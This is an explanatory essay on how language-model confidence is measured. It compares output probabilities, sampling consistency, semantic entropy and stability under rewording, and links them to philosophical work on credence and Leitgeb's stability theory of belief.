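# Measuring how firmly a language model holds an answer: stability under reframing compared with output probabilities

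## What it means to ask how sure a language model is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. They can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so researchers look for ways to measure how confident a model is in its answer. There are several measures, and they can disagree. One common measure is the probability the model gives its answer. Another is whether the answer stays the same when the question's wording or context changes.

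Take the question "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use as a running example. Suppose a model answers "Yes", which is correct. A researcher who wants to know how sure the model is has at least four things to look at:

- The model computes a probability for the word "Yes" before any text appears. Say it is 0.88. This is the output probability.
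- The researcher can put the same question 100 times and count the answers. Say 98 of them are "Yes". This agreement is self-consistency.
- She can ask the model for a percentage, and it may reply "75%". This is stated confidence.
- She can ask in ten different ways, or put some unrelated text in front of the question, and find that nine of the ten answers still name Fincher as the director. This is stability under reframing, where reframing means any change to the prompt that should leave the correct answer as it was.

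The same model could produce all these figures. Philosophers distinguish between credence and firmness, which is relevant to the spread. Credence is a degree of belief, usually modelled as a probability from 0 to 1, while firmness is how hard it is to dislodge something a person already takes to be true. Whether a language model has either is an open question. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but judge the current evidence inconclusive.

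### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *k* has the score xₖ, its probability is

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. The program then picks a token by a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. That is sampling. To get the probability of a longer answer, one multiplies along the chain: if "David" has a probability of 0.90 after "Who directed *Fight Club*?", and "Fincher" has 0.99 after "David", the whole name has about 0.89.

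Temperature matters here because the user, or the company running the model, chooses it. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" were possible, with scores of 2 and 0. "Yes" would get a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5, and 0.73 at 2. The network and its scores are the same in all three cases, but 100 sampled answers would include about 98 "Yes" at 0.5 and about 73 at 2. The gap between 0.88 and 98 out of 100 in the example may therefore exist because the researcher read the probability at one temperature and sampled at another, and it need not reflect anything about Fincher.

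A setting called top-p has a similar effect. It limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p, and a threshold near 0 makes almost any model look perfectly consistent. Keeling and Street suggest that the least distorting choice is a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with p = 1, which excludes no tokens. With those settings, and for an answer one token long, self-consistency is only a slow way to estimate the output probability, and drawing more samples brings the two numbers closer together.

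Longer answers are harder to count, because "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" are one answer in three wordings. Researchers usually group the samples by meaning first. Wang and Zhang (2026) describe the best-known version, semantic entropy, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and the researcher then computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Higher entropy means the model is less sure. If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher and five name Quentin Tarantino, the entropy is 0.20. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Tarantino, it is 1.08.

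A model's stated confidence is also a string of sampled tokens, so one run may produce "75%" and another "90%". Wang and Zhang add that the number may reflect a style of talking about confidence that the model learned in training.

### Tokens, propositions and truth

A proposition is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "*Fight Club* is a film by Fincher" express roughly the same proposition in different tokens. Credences attach to propositions, whereas output probabilities attach to tokens that follow a particular prompt. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are language models rational?* that a model trained only to continue text is meant to match how text goes on in its training data, which is different from representing what is true. If the prompt is "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm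 the proposition as well as "Yes" does, so the probability is split among them. Rewording the prompt as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the probability of "Yes". Some researchers think a suitable formula can convert token probabilities into credences, and others doubt it.

Confidence is also separate from accuracy. A model could give "Yes" a probability of 0.98 when asked whether Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, repeat that answer in every sample and keep it under every rewording. It would be very sure by all those measures and still be wrong. Researchers need many questions to measure how often confidence and accuracy go together, and they do this in two ways.

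### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

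Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 90%, and four of these are right. It gives the other five 60%, and two of these are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points. Because the two groups are the same size, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the gaps, 0.15.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the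 wrong answer has the higher score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

A confidence score can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other. If all ten answers get a confidence of 60%, the ECE is 0 because six of them are right, but the AUROC is 0.5, so the score can't help decide which answers to check. If every right answer gets 95% and every wrong one 85%, the AUROC is 1, but the ECE rises to 0.37 because the wrong answers get far too much confidence.

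Real data show a milder case of the same split. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of language models on 1,953 answers and found an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. They then applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that rescales the scores but keeps their order. The ECE dropped to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610 because it depends only on that order. A poor ECE is therefore easy to fix with a batch of answers already marked right or wrong, while a poor AUROC is much harder to fix.

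A confidence score can do well on both measures without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. They scored each answer only by the difficulty of its question, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score. This score still reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

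Even a score that predicts well whether a model's answers are right may not measure how sure the model is. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate, smaller model to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer was right. It reached an AUROC of 0.863, far above that of stated confidence, without using the internals of the models that had answered. Its score is useful, but a score from an outside judge is hardly a measurement of how sure the answering model was. Keeling and Street likewise distinguish measuring a model's credences from merely eliciting well-calibrated numbers. A user can therefore use ECE and AUROC to judge how far to rely on a score, but not to determine what in the model, if anything, the score measures.

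### What a stability test changes

Self-consistency uses repeated random sampling with a fixed prompt, whereas a stability test changes the prompt or what surrounds it. Researchers have tried quite different kinds of change. Some should give the model no reason to alter its answer, but for others this is less clear.

| Change | Example | Evidence about who directed the film? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" | None intended |
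| Neutral added text | A sentence about library opening hours before the question | None intended |
| Related claims | "Did the director of *Seven* also direct *Fight Club*?" | None if it is a separate question; some if the prompt asserts the claim as fact |
| Challenge by a user | "I don't think that's right." | Little in a bare objection; more if the user gives a reason |

Paraphrase and neutral text are the clean cases. Nothing about library hours bears on Fincher, so if "Yes" turns into "No", something other than evidence moved it. (Paraphrases are rarely perfect, of course. "Did Fincher make *Fight Club*?" could be a question about who produced it.)

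To test related claims, the researcher instead asks the model different questions and checks whether the answers are consistent. A model contradicts itself if it names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* but Tarantino as the director of the 1999 film with Brad Pitt and Edward Norton, which is the same film. Each answer might still stay the same when its question is paraphrased.

A challenge is the hardest kind of reframing to interpret. People reasonably give some weight to a stranger who disagrees with them, and more to one who cites the credits, so a change of answer is not automatically a fault. The change may also have little to do with Fincher, because some models tend to give way to users whatever the question, which is called deference.

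Of the methods Wang and Zhang review, SPUQ ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification") is the closest to a plain stability test. It rewrites the question, inserts extra tokens or rewrites the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and may also change the temperature. It then compares each new answer with the original and averages the similarities, giving more weight to prompts that stayed close to the original. Wang and Zhang associate the spread of answers to one fixed prompt mainly with randomness in the outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt with gaps in what the model knows. The second association is plausible, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it, because a model could have learned a fact thoroughly and still change its answer when the prompt is oddly formatted.

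The terminology in this field is not settled. Xia and colleagues also vary prompts, but they test whether a *confidence score* stays steady while the answer keeps its meaning. They call this robustness, and use "stability" to mean that equivalent answers get similar scores. A model could do well on either measure even if its answers change when the prompt is reworded.

### Why the choice of measurement matters

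Part of the reason is that most people reach commercial models through an interface that returns only what the company chooses, and the trend has been towards returning less. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's Gemini models would supply log-probabilities, the logarithms of their output probabilities, to developers on one of Google's platforms. By August 2026, a developer was asking on Google's forum why the newer models returned none (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that models in the 3.X series no longer return log-probabilities.

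Other companies have set similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request log-probabilities when a model reasons before it answers, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty.

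Providers are also removing controls on sampling. Google ignores temperature and top-p settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, and Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. This fixes Claude's temperature at the value Keeling and Street recommend, and its top-p of 0.99 is very close to theirs. Outside researchers can still sample answers, ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or reword the question. To read probabilities directly, they mostly need models with publicly downloadable parameters or commercial models that still provide probabilities.

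The other reason is how people use these systems. Xia and colleagues point out that prompts often change between applications and users. An output probability of 0.88 applies to one prompt, and the next user will type something else, perhaps with a spelling mistake or underneath a company's long system message. Wang and Zhang note that a confidence score may determine whether the system declines to answer, looks the matter up, or hands the question to a stronger model or a person. If a developer sets the threshold for those decisions using one tidy test prompt, it may be wrong for the wordings that users send.

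## Reading confidence from output probabilities

Output probabilities attach to tokens, so a researcher who wants a model's credence in a proposition, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", needs a rule that converts the probabilities of words like "Yes" and "No" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues proposed such a rule in June 2024 and named it the Minimal Assent Connection. A month later, Keeling and Street examined essentially the same formula and rejected it.

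### From "Yes" to a credence

Suppose a researcher gives a model the question "Is it the case that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and finds these probabilities for the reply:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other ways of assenting, such as "Sure" or "Indeed" | 0.05 |
| Ways of dissenting, such as "No" or "Never" | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.25 |

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence:

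cr(p) = P("Yes" | "Is it the case that p?") = 0.55

This is too low, because "Sure" affirms the proposition as well as "Yes" does. The next step is to add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more":

as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), summed over every assenting reply s, = 0.60

The sum is still too low. Part of the remaining probability goes to replies that avoid the question, for instance by stating that an AI model cannot discuss such matters. A model that dodged half of all questions could never have a credence above 0.5 in anything, even that two and two make four. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compute the same sum for dissent, ds(p), and take assent as a share of the two:

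cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

This formula is the Minimal Assent Connection. Nobody can list every way of assenting, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest a "Yes-No approximation" that uses only those two words. If "No" accounted for 0.12 of the 0.15 in the example, the approximation would give 0.55/0.67, or 0.82. Researchers have to check how close it comes to the full formula for each model. They could also instruct the model to reply with one word, but that changes the text the model is continuing, and Hofweber and colleagues wanted a rule that works on any model as it stands.

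The formula gives a number whether or not the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to continue text has any. They think further training that rewards truthful answers could give its internal states truth as a goal, and the formula would then measure the strength of real beliefs. Even then, it measures what they call revealed belief, so if a model had learned to lie, the formula would give the strength of what it asserts rather than what it believes. They also expect a belief with a higher number to be harder to give up, which is closer to firmness than to credence. The formula doesn't test this, because it uses the reply to a single question with no evidence against the claim.

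### Hedges, settings and wordings

Keeling and Street agree that it is sensible to leave out irrelevant replies such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", which a model gives a little probability after almost any question. But the last quarter of the probability may also include "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure". "Yes" was counted because its meaning expresses an attitude to the proposition, and these words express attitudes too.

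Leaving out words such as "probably" and "unlikely" can matter a good deal. The formula gives 0.80 whether 0.20 of the 0.25 in the example goes to "probably" or to "unlikely", although the model looks less convinced in the second case. Counting "probably" as assent would raise the figure to 0.84 in the first case, and counting "unlikely" as dissent would lower it to 0.63 in the second, but neither fix is quite right, because "probably" is weaker than "Yes". The probability of a word and the degree of confidence it expresses are separate scales, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge, say, 0.70 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one number.

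Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedges on purpose. They want to check whether a model's statements about its own confidence match its credence, which requires computing the credence without those statements. They read "I am quite sure that p" as two claims, p itself and a comment on the speaker, and count only the first as assent. This is reasonable for "I am quite sure" but less so for "probably", because someone who replies "probably" has not asserted p. The argument also weakens as hedges take up more of the probability. If "unsure" had 0.95, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01, the formula would again give 0.80.

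The distortions from temperature and top-p are easier to fix. Hofweber and colleagues can adopt the settings that Keeling and Street recommend, a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. If a model has credences, they should be in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and should not depend on a setting that the user picks. That is an objection to measurements taken at other settings and not to the formula itself.

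The objection about wording is the hardest to answer. Rewording a question can change the probability of "Yes", so reading the credence from one wording seems arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that their definition fixes the question as "Is it the case that p?", but a researcher still has to choose a sentence to replace p, and "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "*Fight Club* is a film by Fincher" may give different probabilities of "Yes".

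A better reply extends what Hofweber and colleagues write about negation. Their formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in p and not-p add up to 1. If they were 0.80 and 0.35, Hofweber and colleagues would keep the definition and treat this as a failure of the model's rationality. Their argument for calling it a fault relies on scoring credences by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The pair 0.80 and 0.35 scores 0.1625 if p is true and 1.0625 if it is false. The pair 0.725 and 0.275, which adds up to 1, scores 0.1513 and 1.0513. The second pair is closer to the truth either way, so a model that aims at truth should not have the first. By analogy, a model whose credence changes with the wording would also be incoherent, and the formula would have correctly revealed the fault.

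This is convincing for small mismatches, but large ones make it doubtful that the numbers are credences at all. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a close relative of the Yes-No approximation. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions, showed the model each of its answers, and asked whether it was correct. The confidence was the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Only one of several rival answers can be correct, so the confidences in them should add up to 1. On average the total differed from 1 by 4.1, which means the model was nearly certain of about five incompatible answers to the same question. We can't tell from the formula whether the model's beliefs are very irrational or the figure mostly measures a habit of replying "True" to whatever answer the prompt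 proposes.

### Repeated sampling from one prompt

Reading a probability directly is practical when the answer is a word or two. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and then the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. No one can list all of those. Sampling gets round the problem. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, write the share of n samples that give the answer y as

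p̂(y) = (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if sample i gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it approximates a quantity by random draws, in the same way that an opinion poll approximates an election. It is unbiased, so it is right on average. If p is the model's actual probability for the answer, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth has two parts:

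p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first part is sampling error, which shrinks toward zero as the number of samples grows. With p = 0.80, the typical error is about 0.13 for 10 samples and 0.04 for 100. The second part comes from the model and doesn't depend on the number of samples. It is 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Self-consistency is therefore a way of reading output probabilities, although it looks like a test of whether an answer holds up. Ten thousand samples from one prompt at a temperature of 1 would show precisely that the model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.80 after that prompt, but they would not show what happens after a paraphrase.

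The method began as a way to get better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had a model reason through a problem several times and kept the most common answer. Five or ten attempts brought most of the gain in accuracy, and the paper lists uncertainty estimates as a further use. It is now common to treat the samples as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's distribution over answers, as *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) does.

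Whether a model's distribution over answers matches how often it is right depends on its training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers at a temperature of 1, used a strong language model to reduce each one to a short form, and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable in models trained further to follow instructions, and in base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

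Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation, partly proved and partly conjectured. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it lowered that probability, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The explanation applies only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer, which it often can't do when it has to reason its way to an answer first.

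Hofweber and colleagues think base models lack beliefs, yet base models are the ones whose output probabilities best match their accuracy. The models that might have beliefs, on their account, are among those whose probabilities match accuracy unreliably. This is not a contradiction, because a believer can be badly calibrated. But if they are right, good calibration is a poor reason to call an output probability a credence.

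### Longer answers

Multiplying token probabilities makes the probability of an answer shrink as the answer grows. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has only 0.36. A common correction is the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

L(s) = exp((1/N) Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x))

where x is the prompt, sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer and N is the number of tokens. For the 20-token sentence this gives 0.95 again. For "David Fincher", with a plain probability of 0.89, the normalised figure is 0.94.

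Once corrected for length, the score is no longer a probability. Suppose a model gives the first names in "David Fincher" and "Quentin Tarantino" a probability of 0.5 each, and is then certain of the surname. Each full name has a probability of 0.5 but a normalised likelihood of about 0.71, so the two likelihoods add up to about 1.41 rather than 1. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalising amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. They note that this is sometimes roughly true, and that the method had worked well in practice with little theory behind it.

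Normalising for length also does nothing about answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with those. Once the sampled answers are in groups, the researcher adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy over the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every answer s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups

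"Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023) illustrates semantic entropy with the question of France's capital. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers are grouped together, with a combined probability of 0.9.

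Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with an entailment model that reads each answer together with the question, since the word "Paris" alone entails nothing. They checked the model against 300 hand-labelled cases, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough.

Semantic entropy describes the whole question, so it reflects credence in any one answer only indirectly. A model that gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69. A model that gives one answer 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over ten others has an entropy of 0.96, which suggests that it is less sure, although it has a clear favourite. The group's probability, p(c | x), is a closer measure of credence in a single answer.

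Those results from 2023 came from models that are now several generations old, but the method is still used. A 2024 paper in *Nature* extended it to detecting hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models sometimes produce, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). Later researchers have mostly tried to make it work with less computing or to fix its failures. One line of work estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activity in a single run, which avoids a five- to tenfold increase in computing. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses semantic entropy as a baseline and lists a variant designed to fix its failures on long responses. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two measures in this part by estimating the group probabilities from length-normalised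 likelihoods.

Small samples can also make the entropy estimate too low. If a model gives "Fincher" 0.88, ten samples have a 28% chance of all naming him, which would make the estimated entropy zero. *SENECA* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to correct for answers that the sample missed. It also distinguishes two easily confused versions of the method. The original adds up the probabilities that the model gave its answers, while "discrete" semantic entropy only counts the samples in each group, so it needs no access to probabilities.

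The difference between the two versions turns out to be tiny. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares several measures on Gemma-7B, a small open model, by how well they separate right from wrong answers:

| Measure (AUROC) | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ | SVAMP | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.724 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.726 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
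| Entropy without grouping | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.835 | 0.678 |
| Probability of "True" when asked about the answer | 0.670 | 0.598 | 0.647 | 0.573 | 0.790 |

Counting does as well as reading probabilities, as one would expect if both estimate the same distribution. Grouping by meaning helps a lot on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and very little on SVAMP, where the answers are numbers. Asking the model whether an answer is true, the method most like the Minimal Assent Connection, does worst on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, BioASQ, it beats only ungrouped entropy.

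Grouping may not be worth the effort, however. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty from a single answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step, and reports that this score beats methods based on sampling and grouping, which need more computation. As *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) explains, the aim is to approximate the probability of the most likely answer without searching for it. The score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so "David Fincher" at 0.89 would get 0.12. The 2024 paper also found that normalising for length can make the approximation worse. Semantic entropy is still a standard point of comparison, but whether it outperforms simpler methods is disputed.

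### The text in front of the answer

The practical importance of Keeling and Street's point about wording depends on how much the text before an answer changes the answer's probability. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, published in May, and found a very large effect, well beyond the percentage point or two that one could ignore.

Kim and Kang gave four sets of questions to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model produced a short answer and stated a probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then measured the answer's length-normalised likelihood, changing only the text in front of it. They kept the answer, the stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was correct fixed. This likelihood is the "token score" in the table, which gives averages over the 20 combinations.

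| Text before the answer | Token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The same answers look doubtful after a bare question and fairly certain after the prompt that produced them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it ranks the answers better than the token score in the first two rows and worse in the last two. A simple rescaling of the token scores could not cause this reversal, because it would leave their AUROC unchanged.

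Calibration changed as well. After the bare question, the average absolute difference between the ECE of the token score and that of stated confidence was 0.304. Moving to the original prompt changed the difference between the two by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself. It also reversed which score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. Kim and Kang counted only reversals that the statistical intervals supported in both contexts. The token score's average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308), but the score went from too low in 18 combinations after the bare question to too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

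Most of the change came with the instruction to give a short guess. This is probably because the model might well begin its reply to a bare question with "The film was directed by", which leaves little probability for an answer that starts with "David". If so, part of the effect comes from one answer having many possible wordings, the problem that grouping by meaning is supposed to solve. The model also gives answers higher probability in the context where it produced them. Kim and Kang compared each answer with one that the same model gave under the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two answers had nearly the same score, but after the original prompt, the answer produced under that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

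The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and about half as large in base models. It was much smaller when the models chose a lettered option, which is closer to the yes-or-no question in the Minimal Assent Connection. With lettered options, the ECE comparison changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. Restricting the choice of answers therefore helps but doesn't guarantee a small effect.

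Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. Someone who wants to filter a model's answers can deal with this by reading the probability under the prompt that the system actually uses. That doesn't help someone who wants to know the model's credence, because it gives no reason to treat the probability under any one prompt as the model's real degree of belief.

### Confidence over classes of equivalent prompts

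Matta and colleagues, writing in July 2026, build independence from wording into the definition. They put all prompts that ask the same thing into a class [x], and all answers that mean the same thing into a class [y]. Confidence is then

c([x], [y]) = P(A = [y])

where A is whichever class of answers is in fact correct for [x], and P is a probability over the ways the world might be. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" belong to one class, so they have the same confidence by definition. If a measurement gives 0.80 for one and 0.60 for the other, at least one of the figures is not the confidence.

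The definition assumes that prompts and answers divide cleanly into classes by meaning, and that each question has exactly one correct class of answers. "Who directed *Fight Club*?" meets these conditions, but "Who made *Fight Club*?" may not. The definition also describes an ideal believer. Matta and colleagues don't assume that any model has such a credence function, only that a model's figures must fit one to be treated as coherent probabilities.

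Matta and colleagues connect the ideal to something measurable by assuming that the probability of sampling an answer from the model equals the model's credence in it, which they call sampling faithfulness. They don't justify this assumption, but they point out that work on self-consistency usually makes it without saying so. Keeling and Street find this link missing, because they know of no mechanism that would make the distribution of a model's answers reliably reflect its credences.

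In their main experiment, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This share differed by 0.163 on average between two paraphrases of the same factual prompt. Some of that difference is due to chance. If the true share were 0.80 under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples would still differ by about 0.11 on average. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates differences between probabilities near 0.5. With two possible one-token answers, if one answer had a probability of 0.60 under one wording and 0.40 under the other, those probabilities would become 0.69 and 0.31. In nine other models, however, the average spread across rephrasings ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and the larger figures are hard to attribute to chance.

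A second test used two-step questions, such as "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Anyone who can answer that should be at least as confident about "In which city was David Fincher born?" In 31% of cases, the model's confidence was higher for the two-step question. Matta and colleagues suggest that the model's credences may be incoherent or that sampling may not reflect them faithfully. They argue that in either case, the figures can't be treated as coherent probabilities.

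The class-based definition meets Keeling and Street's objection that choosing one wording is arbitrary, because the definition gives no wording priority. But it doesn't provide a single number when the wordings produce different ones. A researcher could average them, but Keeling and Street note that this would need its own argument for why the average should track the model's credence.

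## Philosophical accounts of full belief that comes in degrees

Researchers who convert token probabilities into a single number are trying to measure a credence. A stability test may measure something else, because two people with the same credence can differ in how easily they would change their minds. Philosophers have used "degree of belief" for both. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* lists three things the phrase could mean: how confident a person is that a claim is true (credence), how willing she is to assent to it in conversation, and how much evidence it would take to make her abandon it (firmness). The second is close to what the Minimal Assent Connection computes.

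### Equal credences that respond differently to evidence

Suppose Ana has a coin that she knows is fair, and Ben has a coin of unknown bias. Ben starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible bias as equally likely. Both have a credence of 0.5 that their next toss will land heads. Then each coin lands heads four times in a row. Ana's credence in heads on the fifth toss is still 0.5, because four heads in a row from a fair coin are luck. Ben's rises to 5/6, because with a uniform prior the credence in heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2).

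The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this resistance to change resilience. To measure it, one lists things a person might learn, finds the largest change any of them would make to her credence, and subtracts that change from 1. If the list covers the results of the first four tosses, Ana's credence has a resilience of 1. Ben's could move from 1/2 to 5/6 or 1/6, a change of 1/3, so its resilience is 2/3. The figure depends on the list. If it contained only facts about the weather, both credences would have a resilience of 1.

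Ana and Ben both have a credence of 0.5, but they differ in their conditional credences, the credences they would have if they learned something more, which that number doesn't show. Likewise, an output probability read after one prompt doesn't show how the probability would change if the model were given more information.

Neither Ana nor Ben believes that the next toss will land heads, so this case doesn't involve full belief. But the same difference can arise at higher credences. Suppose Ana knows that her coin lands heads 90% of the time, while Ben, starting from his uniform prior, has seen eight heads in eight tosses. Both have a credence of 0.9 in heads. After five tails in a row, Ana's is still 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6. If both had believed that the next toss would land heads, Ben's belief would have been much easier to dislodge.

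### Belief as high credence, and the lottery

The simplest account of full belief is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke. It holds that a rational person believes a claim exactly when her credence in it reaches some threshold above 1/2. The account does not include firmness as a property of belief.

Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that lotteries are a problem for the view that a rational person believes a claim when her credence in it reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a fair lottery has ten tickets and exactly one winner. Her credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.9, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she also believes whatever follows from her beliefs taken together, she believes that all ten tickets will lose. But she is certain that one of them will win, so her beliefs contradict each other.

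With a higher threshold, the problem returns in a larger lottery. For a threshold of 0.99, 100 tickets are enough. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but belief would then require certainty, which is stricter than the ordinary idea of belief. Another response is to deny that a rational person must believe the conjunction of her beliefs. This has a drawback too, since people routinely combine several beliefs to reach a conclusion.

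### Leitgeb's stability theory

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, keeps the conjunctions and a modified form of the threshold. On this theory, a rational person's credence in what she believes must be high and must stay high if she learns anything compatible with her beliefs. "Stability" here describes how credences respond to new information, not how a model's answers respond to a changed prompt, although researchers have since modelled a test for language models on the theory.

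To state it exactly, divide the possibilities into a finite list and let S be the set of those that a person's beliefs leave open. With a threshold of 1/2, S is stable if

P(S | E) > 1/2 for every E that is compatible with S and has a probability above 0

Her strongest belief, the one from which all her others follow, is that the truth lies somewhere in S. Leitgeb proved that if S is stable, her beliefs are consistent, she believes whatever follows from them, and she believes exactly those claims whose probability is at least P(S). P(S) is therefore a Lockean threshold, but its value depends on her credences.

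There is a quick way to check a set. The most damaging thing she could learn is that the truth is either one particular possibility in S or something outside S. S survives this if every possibility in it is more probable than everything outside it put together. (A set with a probability of 1 is always stable.)

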